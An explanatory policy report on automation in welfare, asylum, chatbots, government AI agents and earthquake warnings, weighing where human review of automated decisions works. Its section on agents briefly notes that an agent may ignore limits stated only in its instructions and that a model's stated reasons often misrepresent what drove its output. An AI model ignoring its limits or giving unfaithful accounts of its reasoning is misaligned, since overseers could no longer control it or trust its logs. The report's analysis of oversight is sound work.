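Legal advice was the simplest safeguard for Robodebt, since a few lawyers had identified the fault before the department sent any letters. It would have helped less in the Netherlands, because a lawyer advising the tax authority in 2015 could truthfully have said that the country's highest administrative court allowed full recovery. Someone also needed to ask how the rule would affect a family that had lost one receipt, and to have the power to object.

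The burden of proof may be the most important common factor, because it turned missing information into debts. A person may fail to answer a letter because they have moved house, don't understand it or no longer have the payslip, none of which is evidence about their earnings. If the agency had been required to treat silence as "unknown", it would have had to look for other evidence or drop the case, and most Robodebt demands would never have gone out. The department had the legal power to get the records from employers itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

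Appeals could not make up for this. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases, but nobody appealed in another 62,784. A state audit found that the unemployment agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). Bauserman understood and objected promptly, but still lost the tax refund. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it.

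Senior officials had reasons not to examine Robodebt too closely. Its expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so every call from a confused recipient reduced the savings. A wrongful debt also looks the same as a genuine one in a table of money recovered, at least until someone wins a refund. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The scheme never saved as much as promised, partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

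### Would a caseworker's review have prevented the harm?

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the royal commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. This seems to suggest that a caseworker should have reviewed every case, an idea that Michigan's figures allow us to test roughly.

| | Decided by computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
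|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

If investigators had also reviewed the first group, and had done as well as they did with the second, about 17,700 of those fraud findings would have been wrong instead of 34,200. But the agency did not assign cases at random. It may have sent investigators the cases with the strongest evidence, which would make their review look more effective than it was, or the most difficult ones, which would make it look less effective. Even if their review did reduce errors, more than two in five of the fraud findings that went to an investigator were wrong.

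Since August 2015, only trained staff have been able to decide that someone committed fraud, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In the year to September 2016, judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. This suggests that many decisions still went out before anyone had collected the relevant facts. However, the figure doesn't directly measure the reviewers' accuracy, because it isn't limited to fraud decisions and people often bring new facts to a hearing.

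In 2015, before the online platform existed, Australia ran a scheme close to Robodebt in which caseworkers handled cases manually. They still used the tax office's figures to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. A conscientious caseworker following those instructions would have sent the claimant in the example the same wrong demand. Under the older practice, the caseworker would have asked the employer for the dates of employment and found that there was no debt.

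The older kind of review would have prevented most of the harm, mainly by making Robodebt impossible on the planned scale. The department wanted to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the previous rate of about 20,000 files a year. It would have had to hire thousands of people or, more sensibly, keep focusing on the files with the largest discrepancies. The royal commission thought those files had probably already yielded most of the money people really owed.

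Caseworkers would have made much less difference in the Netherlands, where officials were already reviewing cases. Better reviewers could have refused to suspect parents for using a particular childminding agency. But a careful, fair-minded official who found the missing €500 in the earlier example would still have demanded €8,000, and until October 2019 the courts would have agreed.

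## Which decisions about benefits can be automated, and which need an official?

Software can approve many benefit claims, but an official should make any decision to refuse, cut or reclaim a benefit or to accuse someone of fraud. This rule would have prevented Robodebt's automatic debts and Michigan's automatic fraud findings, but not the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials handled many of the cases. It also does little for people whom software wrongly selects for investigation, and an investigation can be a serious burden even if they keep their benefit.

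### Software grants, an official refuses

The case for the rule is that the two kinds of mistake hurt different people. Taxpayers share the loss when software wrongly grants £500, but a wrong refusal of the same amount may leave one person unable to pay the rent, and they also have to notice the error and challenge it.

Automatic approvals can also give officials more time for difficult cases. Suppose an agency has enough staff to spend 20 minutes on each of 10,000 claims. If software approves 8,000 straightforward ones, officials can spend 100 minutes on each of the remaining 2,000. But the agency might cut staff instead, in which case an official would still sign each refusal but have no extra time to consider it.

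Canada's immigration department uses a version of this rule for visitor visas. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India and later added other countries. Software trained on past applications sorts new ones by complexity. It finds the most routine applicants eligible, and an officer then checks for problems such as a criminal record before making the final decision. Officers assess everyone else's eligibility themselves. The software can't refuse an application or recommend refusal.

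Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) goes further and approves some payments without involving an official. People waiting for their first regular payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The department awarded 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, averaging about £570. A machine-learning model flags requests with a high risk of fraud. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an employee reviews each request the model flags and approves or declines it. If neither the model nor another fraud check flags a request, the department approves it automatically. DWP says its ultimate safeguard is that a human always makes the decision, but this applies only to flagged requests.

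Amsterdam is more cautious with municipal tax relief for people with low incomes and little savings. Since July 2025, software has picked out the requests that qualify, but an official makes every final decision, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Discharge advice tool*. When a request clearly meets the income and savings limits, the official's approval probably adds little.

### Wrong grants, longer waits and suspicious reviewers

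A benefit granted in error can still hurt the person who receives it. Suppose software misreads a rent record and pays a tenant £20 a week too much. A year later the agency finds the mistake and asks for £1,040, which the tenant has spent. British law lets DWP reclaim overpaid Universal Credit even when it made the mistake itself. An agency that automates grants to save money should be ready to cover the cost of its errors, unless the claimant misled it. At the least, an official should decide whether to reclaim the money.

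The agency also has to define a grant strictly. If software awards £300 a month to someone entitled to £400, it has refused £100 a month. If it closes a claim because a document did not arrive in time, it has refused the whole claim, even if it labels the claim "expired".

People whom the software doesn't approve have to wait longer. The difference is small for British advances. The median request was paid on the same day if no fraud check flagged it, and a day later if the model flagged it and an employee approved it. But the median doesn't show the longest waits, and the comparison leaves out people whom an employee wrongly refused.

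Officials may also treat a referral as a sign of guilt. A Canadian officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility can usually infer that the software did not classify the case as routine. The reason might be innocent, such as an unusual job, but the officer starts with a hint that something is wrong.

DWP has a good way to reduce this problem. It mixes some low-risk requests in with the flagged ones, and doesn't tell reviewers the risk rating or whether the model made the referral. Reviewing the low-risk requests also shows how much fraud the model misses. But DWP does not say how many low-risk requests each reviewer sees. If nearly every case is high-risk, reviewers will soon learn to expect fraud.

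### Why Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check

Amsterdam abandoned its Smart Check model even though it left every decision about welfare to officials. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who chose which new applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a wrongful investigation harms applicants even if they eventually receive the benefit. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of applications, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

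Smart Check's designers took a lot of care. The system used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its model let staff see how each item affected the score. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the decision, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*.

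The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results and gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
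| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

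That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't treat innocent people equally. The figures imply that about 53 in 100 Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 40 in 100 non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 in 100 of each group, a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 26% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one 35%. No model that makes mistakes can equalise all four measures when the groups differ like this, so someone has to make a political choice between them. City councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

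To correct the bias, the city gave more weight in training to past cases where a Western applicant's application had problems or a non-Western applicant's was fine, and less weight to the rest. Before this, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. Afterwards it wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

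The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners. In internal tests the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, so the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

In the pilot, Smart Check led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

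A low threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model predicted far too many problems. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if half the applicants were women, an unbiased model would still produce a gap as large as 2.5 percentage points (14% of women wrongly flagged and 11.5% of men) about one time in eight. The measure of bias also depended on staff deciding which flags were wrong, and the city admitted its labels were open to interpretation.

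If caseworkers had kept selecting independently from the same applications, the city could have seen whether they would have treated the same women any better. The Pulitzer Center's account says a human reviewed the applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. The review in the Pulitzer Center's account may have been the check that came after the model flagged an application.

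In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. By then Amsterdam had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Stopping could be justified by performance alone, since the model led to more investigations without finding a clearly higher share of problems. But it left the city relying on caseworkers, whose selections the city's own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

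### Who the British model flags

DWP judges the fairness of its advances model by a different standard from Amsterdam's. It compares how often the model flags people in a group with how often those flags are correct. A flag counts as correct if an employee refused the advance. DWP publishes the results as ratios, where 2 means twice as likely as in the comparison group.

| Group and comparison | Likelihood of being flagged | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
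|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

Flags on UK and non-UK nationals are correct about equally often, so the model is nearly equally reliable for both by DWP's standard. It fails Amsterdam's standard badly because it wrongly flags non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often as UK nationals. This is because it flags them 2.27 times as often overall, and about the same share of those flags are wrong. The result for people aged 55–65 is worse, because the model flags them more often and those flags are correct less often.

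The model flags couples almost as often as single people, but its flags on couples are only a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP's standard also misses this problem, because the department counts this as a good outcome when both ratios are below 1. A test that checked how far each ratio was below 1 would have raised a concern.

DWP concluded there was minimal concern about discrimination, partly because a human reviews every flagged request, but it also decided to retrain the model. It fairly points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so the figures for a group include people who only pretended to belong to it. But human review can correct a wrong flag only after the model has singled the person out.

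The 2025 analysis covered age but no other legally protected characteristic, because too few flagged claimants had answered the department's equality questions. An internal analysis from February 2024 also found disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Amnesty International has warned that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

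The savings from this scrutiny look small. Over three years, employees rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, saving less than £5 million, according to a letter from DWP's most senior official reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). That is at most about £700 per rejected request, and DWP has not disclosed what the model cost. DWP says its other controls prevented much more fraud. For comparison, it overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion across all benefits in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

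DWP also says the model is about three times better at finding fraud than picking requests at random. It could still raise many false alarms. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of the flagged ones would be, and the other 94% would come from honest people. An agency that wants to justify such a model should publish its precision, which is the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent. This will matter more if DWP deploys the four other machine-learning models it was developing or testing in 2025.

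### When disagreeing means writing a report

A rule that only an official may refuse a benefit is weak if the official finds it much easier to agree with the software. Caseworkers in one Dutch city use a program called Avola when deciding who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that programmers have coded from benefits law, and does not learn from past cases. The caseworker has the final say.

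de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied this arrangement with eight people from the city government, ombudsmen's offices and campaign groups. A legal adviser from one of the groups pointed out that caseworkers might feel pressed not to disagree with Avola. They are short of time, and a caseworker who departs from its recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality-control staff then check.

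Suppose Avola recommends a refusal because a government register still shows the claimant's old address. A caseworker who accepts the recommendation can move on to the next file, while one who doubts it has to find the right address, write the report and perhaps defend it. Even a conscientious caseworker with 30 more files to finish will sometimes let a small doubt go. If the claimant never complains, nobody learns that the caseworker had a doubt.

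This is plausible, but the study did not measure how often caseworkers gave in. In Allegheny County, call workers departed from wrong scores even when doing so required a supervisor's approval. The Dutch city could not work this out from its own records either, because it did not track Avola's errors. Its impact assessment described them as "so marginal that no number can be attached".

An agency can remove much of the pressure by asking for written reasons for every refusal, whether or not the software recommended it. Agreeing with a recommended refusal would then take as much work as rejecting it. Quality-control staff should also check a sample of the cases where the caseworker agreed, since automation bias would appear there.

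### An address change, a disability assessment and a fraud accusation

Another way to decide what to automate is to sort tasks by how much they vary and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) does this in *AI and the Public Sector*, published by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign.

| | Errors unlikely to affect rights, and usually reversible | Errors could interfere with rights |
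|---|---|---|
| Routine task | Suitable for AI | Efficient, but may be unsuitable |
| Varied task | Possibly suitable, though inefficient | Unjustifiable |

Software can record a claimant's new address and ask the claimant to confirm it, and anyone can correct a typing error later. But an official should decide on any benefit cut that follows from the change, because an address may determine how much help a tenant gets with rent and where the agency sends its letters. If a request for evidence goes to the wrong flat, the claimant could lose the benefit for not replying.

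A disability assessment belongs in the "unjustifiable" box because two people with the same diagnosis may differ greatly in what they can do, and a wrong refusal could leave someone without money for food or care. The matrix is less helpful for deciding which parts of the assessment to automate. Software could book the appointment or check that a medical report has arrived. If the law entitles everyone with a certain diagnosis to the benefit, software could also grant it immediately, without an assessment. The matrix doesn't distinguish between granting and refusing, although a routine check that can safely grant a benefit may do serious harm if it is also used to refuse one.

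A fraud accusation involves two tasks. Deciding whether someone meant to cheat is varied work with serious consequences, so it needs an official. Comparing a claim with wage records is routine, but an error can start an investigation or stop a payment. Mackenzie-Gray Scott calls this combination of routine work and high stakes potentially the most complex case, and the matrix gives no clear answer for it. If the software is rarely wrong, reviewers are more likely to stop looking for errors.

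The grant-but-not-refuse rule doesn't help here either, because a fraud check never grants anything. It either leaves people alone or flags them as suspicious. An agency has to decide using evidence about its own system, including how many honest people it flags, who they are and whether caseworkers would choose better. Amsterdam stopped using its system after collecting much of this evidence, while DWP published part of it and kept using its own.

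Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. That task would be much easier to automate, because someone picked by mistake would usually just get an unnecessary letter and perhaps submit an application that fails.

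## Can an official oversee chatbots, AI case summaries and AI agents?

Officials can oversee these systems, but rarely just by reading and approving the output. A caseworker can check a risk score against the claimant's file, but one who relies on an AI summary instead of reading the file has nothing to check the summary against. A chatbot answers the public before any official sees the question. An AI agent, which uses other software to work towards a goal, may take dozens of steps between human checks.

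### Does checking a summary use up the time it saves?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review often makes no sense for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, which will attempt any task someone describes in words. They write about policing but expect the same problem in other public services. When software scores how well two faces match, an officer adds information the software lacked, such as where the suspect was that night, rather than redoing the comparison. But when a model summarises a case, it does the officer's own analysis. To find a mistake, the officer must already know the right analysis, which makes the summary unnecessary, or work it out from the documents, which leaves little or no time saved.

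Suppose an official needs 60 minutes to read and summarise a 50-page interview, and a model can do it almost instantly. If a proper check of the model's summary takes 45 minutes, the agency saves 15 minutes. A 5-minute check saves 55, but the official has time to read only the summary and two or three pages of the interview. That may be enough to notice that the summary names the wrong country, but not that it leaves out a threat described on page 37.

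Asking the model to justify its summary doesn't solve this. Relins and Birks cite research showing that a model's stated reasons often don't reflect what determined its output.

Their argument is stronger for information the summary omits than for information it includes, because confirming a statement can be much quicker than finding it. If the summary gives a page number for the date an applicant fled, an official can check the date in a minute or two. The table assumes ten such statements per summary and 90 seconds to check each one.

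| Check | Average time | Time saved | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim the summary | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | Obvious mistakes and contradictions |
| Follow every source link | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | Invented or distorted statements |
| Follow the links, but read one interview in ten in full | 18 minutes | 42 minutes | The same, plus how often summaries omit something important |
| Read every interview in full | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | Most errors, including omissions |

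Source links and sampling can therefore keep much of the gain. But the links lead only to passages the model used, and the full readings correct omissions in only one summary in ten. That may be acceptable for a routine letter, but probably not for a decision on whether to send someone back to a country where they fear torture.

### Asylum summaries in Britain

In 2024 the Home Office, which decides British asylum claims, tested a tool that summarises interview transcripts. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the tool reviewed each transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Those figures imply averages of about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. Forty-nine minutes is long enough to read most transcripts, so many caseworkers were probably still reading them and using the summary to orient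 themselves. However, the caseworkers logged their own times, and the comparison group had only 15 people.

The time saving also excludes the work of technical specialists, who checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. If they spent more than 23 minutes on each summary, the pilot saved no time overall. The Home Office found that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions, but this result applies only to summaries that had passed the specialists' check.

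All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on ministers' letters and freedom of information replies, reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22%. If those 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 17% and 28%. The Home Office may have marked these summaries more strictly than those in the pilot. The tool uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes.

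If 22% of all summaries were faulty, a thousand would include 220 bad ones, and specialists who checked three of the thousand would usually find one or none. Caseworkers have to catch the rest. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister says caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Those who do should notice many of the faults, but the tool will save them less time than its supporters might hope. Skipping the reading would save more time and let more errors through. The Home Office could investigate this by checking whether decisions in the cases with faulty summaries repeated the errors.

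Claimants could help too, because they would notice a threat missing from the summary faster than a specialist would. They can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they can't see the summary, and Open Rights Group says that the Home Office doesn't tell them it used AI.

The Home Office told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers find their way around interviews and policy, and that it will publish new evaluations. The borders inspector, who found last year that one tool's reliability varied, may also examine the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

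The pilots offer some evidence in favour of source links. A few users said the summaries saved them little time because they contained no references to the transcript. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple. A second tool, which searches policy on applicants' home countries and gives references, saved 37 minutes per case. The two tools do different jobs, so the references may not explain the difference in time saved.

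### A near miss in social work

A British social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different", according to a participant in *Fault Lines*, a study by Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026). The participant said the client might have got the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary, but gave the account second-hand and didn't say what the error was. The incident still shows that review can work, at least when the mistake is glaring and the reviewer knows the case. We can't tell how many subtler mistakes other social workers missed, and Lyu and colleagues found that councils rarely consider near misses when they measure how well AI is working.

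In social work, too, *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that some social workers spend a few minutes checking AI notes and others spend hours, and that nobody has established how much checking is enough. Some staff use AI in secret, so managers can't arrange a review of the summaries it produces. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' study said that more than a thousand people a month were using ChatGPT on their council's network, and others described staff pasting in confidential case notes.

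Checking cases one at a time can miss a pattern across them, as with risk scores. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) describes research in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when summarising case notes. An agency can look for such bias by changing only the gender in the notes and running the model again. This research suggests that statistical comparison can sometimes detect bias in free text if someone funds the study, although Relins and Birks argue that it can't readily do so.

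They also recommend using a narrower tool wherever one is enough, and pausing the use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is enough evidence about each use. The first recommendation is easier to accept than the second, because some tasks are much easier to check than others. Probation officers in England and Wales use a tool called Justice Transcribe to record their meetings with offenders. The justice ministry says the tool saved 25,000 hours over 150,000 meetings in trials, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. That is ten minutes per meeting, so a ten-minute check of each record would cancel the saving unless the ministry has already subtracted checking time. But the officer was in the room and has the recording, so even a short check can catch many errors.

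English councils are trying both kinds of tool in planning. One, Extract, turns old planning maps and documents into data, which an officer can compare with the original. The other, a prototype, gives an initial assessment of applications to extend or alter a home. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* reports that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment. The government hopes to halve the processing time. If it counts on that saving, officers will be under pressure to review quickly.

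### New York's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. Journalists tested it five months later, and The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) quotes a housing expert who called some of its information "dangerously inaccurate". The chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

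The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged its problems but said it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Officials improved some answers, apparently restricted the questions it would take, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal advice. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and the city took it down by 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first reports of problems. Its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

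The warning was a poor substitute for oversight because it left users to check the answers, and anyone who already knew the law on tips wouldn't have needed to ask. Officials can't approve each answer without turning the service into an ordinary enquiry desk, but they could have written a few hundred common questions, had city lawyers answer them, and launched the chatbot only once its answers matched the lawyers'. They could then have repeated the test after every change to the model or the law.

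Some errors would still get through, so staff should read a sample of real conversations every week. For questions about evictions, wages or benefits, the chatbot could show the official text or pass the user to an employee. With users' permission, the agency should also keep enough of a record to contact anyone who received a wrong answer, because correcting the chatbot doesn't help an employer who has already followed its advice, or that employer's staff.

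### The Emirates' plan for half of government

An AI agent can act on the kind of bad advice that a chatbot could only give. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister saying that AI can now carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". Ministers' performance reviews will depend partly on how quickly they adopt AI agents.

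The agents the government has launched so far sound more modest. The first, released in May, work in procurement, tax auditing, technical support and customer service, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The customer service agent finds information for human staff. If that counts towards the 50%, the target is a poor measure of how much authority the government is handing over. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, finance executive Mohamed Roushdy says the target is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists.

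*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that in August the official Huda Al Hashimi used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". In October the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and that both people and AI systems will audit the logs. The government has ruled out agents for about 30% of services because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. Al Olama also called any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line", and said that the institution using an agent is responsible for any harm to citizens.

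Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, called the Emirates' plan to use AI agents reckless soon after its announcement. They argue that an agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and that a long chain of automated steps makes errors hard to trace. They also expect citizens to have to prove that the system is wrong, perhaps without ever reaching a person. Their examples include Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, which didn't involve agents but support the point about the burden of proof. Neither the critics nor the OECD's incident monitor has evidence of harm in the Emirates. The monitor classes the plan as a hazard in *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026).

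Al Olama's October statement partly answers the critics. An agent kept away from livelihoods couldn't freeze a single mother's childcare benefit, one of their examples. But the red line is hard to draw. Al Olama said the government can tolerate more autonomy in some document renewals, but another of the critics' examples is a migrant worker who loses legal status because an agent can't interpret the employer's paperwork and refuses to renew a residency permit. As with benefits, granting and refusing carry different risks, so the Emirates would do better to classify the possible decisions rather than the services.

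### Where to stop an agent

Approving an agent's work only at the end is too late to catch many mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per case and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, about 18% of cases will contain at least one mistake. An official who sees only the finished letter may not know that the agent opened the wrong person's tax record at step four.

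Approving all 20 steps would take too long, and automation bias would soon set in. Al Olama's comparison with banks is more useful. In a bank's "maker and checker" system, one employee prepares a payment and another approves it, and the limits depend on the sum. Al Hammadi, in *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, likewise recommends giving an agent only the independence its task needs. For an agent that handles changes of address for a benefits agency, the permissions might look like this:

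| Action | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|
| Open the claimant's own file | The agent |
| Record the new address | The agent, once the claimant confirms it |
| Increase the payment | The agent, up to a fixed amount |
| Reduce or stop the payment | An official who has seen the evidence |
| Open another person's file or delete a record | An official |

The agency should build these limits into its payment and records systems, because an agent may misread or ignore limits that exist only in its written instructions. A daily cap on the number of cases would also help with the critics' worry about scale, since a fault that affects 50 people before someone investigates is much easier to correct than one that affects 50,000. Officials can use the same approach when an agent changes the rules for later cases. In Brazil's ALICE 360, for example, people must approve any change to the price categories.

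Action logs let investigators reconstruct a case, but they prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. An agent that handles 10,000 cases a day, at 20 steps per case, produces 200,000 log entries a day. The Emirates' AI auditors could search these for unusual behaviour, and people should also read some complete cases at random, in case the AI auditors miss the same errors as the agent. Al Olama said the control tower records every "specific thought" as well as every action. Given the research that Relins and Birks cite, investigators should treat those written thoughts as clues and rely more on which records the agent opened and what it changed.

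Some failures won't show up in any single case. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city whose AI system balances costs, environmental targets and performance. None of its decisions is clearly wrong, but investment gradually moves towards neighbourhoods already doing well. Elected officials have to decide beforehand what the system may pursue and which trade-offs they will accept, and then check where the money went.

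People also need a way to reach an official who can change the result. The employee who answers the telephone should be able to see the AI agent's log, stop its work on the case and reverse what it has done, not just read out what it decided. If the agent has proposed cutting a benefit, payments should continue until an official has heard the claimant's side.

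## Who should decide on a disaster warning?

Software has to send earthquake warnings by itself, because people have only seconds before the shaking reaches them. An operator has a few minutes to check a possible wildfire on camera, and a forecaster may have days to question a flood forecast. In each case, officials who answer to the public should decide beforehand how likely a disaster must be before a warning goes out. This is a value judgment, because it weighs the risk that people drown in a missed flood against the wages and sleep they lose in a needless evacuation.

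### Earthquakes: seconds to act

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves, followed by slower ones that do most of the damage. Warning systems detect the fast waves and try to alert people before the slower ones arrive. In ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs in California, Oregon and Washington, ground sensors send readings to data centres, where software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and which areas will shake. If the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5, phone apps and other services deliver a warning to the public.

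According to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* (2025), a warning should generally go out within 20 seconds of the start of an earthquake, and the people closest to the earthquake will not get one in time. An employee who took 15 seconds to look at the readings would use up most of those 20 seconds.

The important human decision is therefore where to set the threshold. USGS set it below the level at which damage is likely because the system sometimes underestimates magnitude, as Lux, Smith and colleagues explain in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (2024). As a result, some people will take cover from harmless earthquakes, which seems a fair tradeoff.

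Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert detected 95 events that it estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more, and 94 were real earthquakes. It placed three of these more than 100 kilometres from their true location, which Lux and colleagues count as misses, and it produced no result for four other earthquakes at the edge of its network. The Congressional Research Service counts 12 missed earthquakes over the same period, apparently using a broader definition. Alerts can also arrive too late. Saunders and Wald (2025) found in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* that users reported more late and missing alerts than ShakeAlert's issue times would suggest.

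On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert warned people, some of them hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area, of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. The software had mistaken readings from five sensors for a single earthquake. Three sensors gave false readings because of faulty communications with the data centres, one had malfunctioned and one had picked up local noise, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reports that staff on watch could only check the data after the alert had gone out and then remove it from the website.

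The system needs data from at least four sensors before it sends an alert. This is good protection if sensors fail independently, but here one fault affected three of them. If the software had counted those three as one, it would have had only three signals, one short of the minimum. Such a rule could also delay or block a real warning wherever several sensors share a connection, so someone has to decide whether a false alert is worse than a late or missed one. Six days after the false alert, members of Congress asked USGS about its criteria for sending alerts, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (2025).

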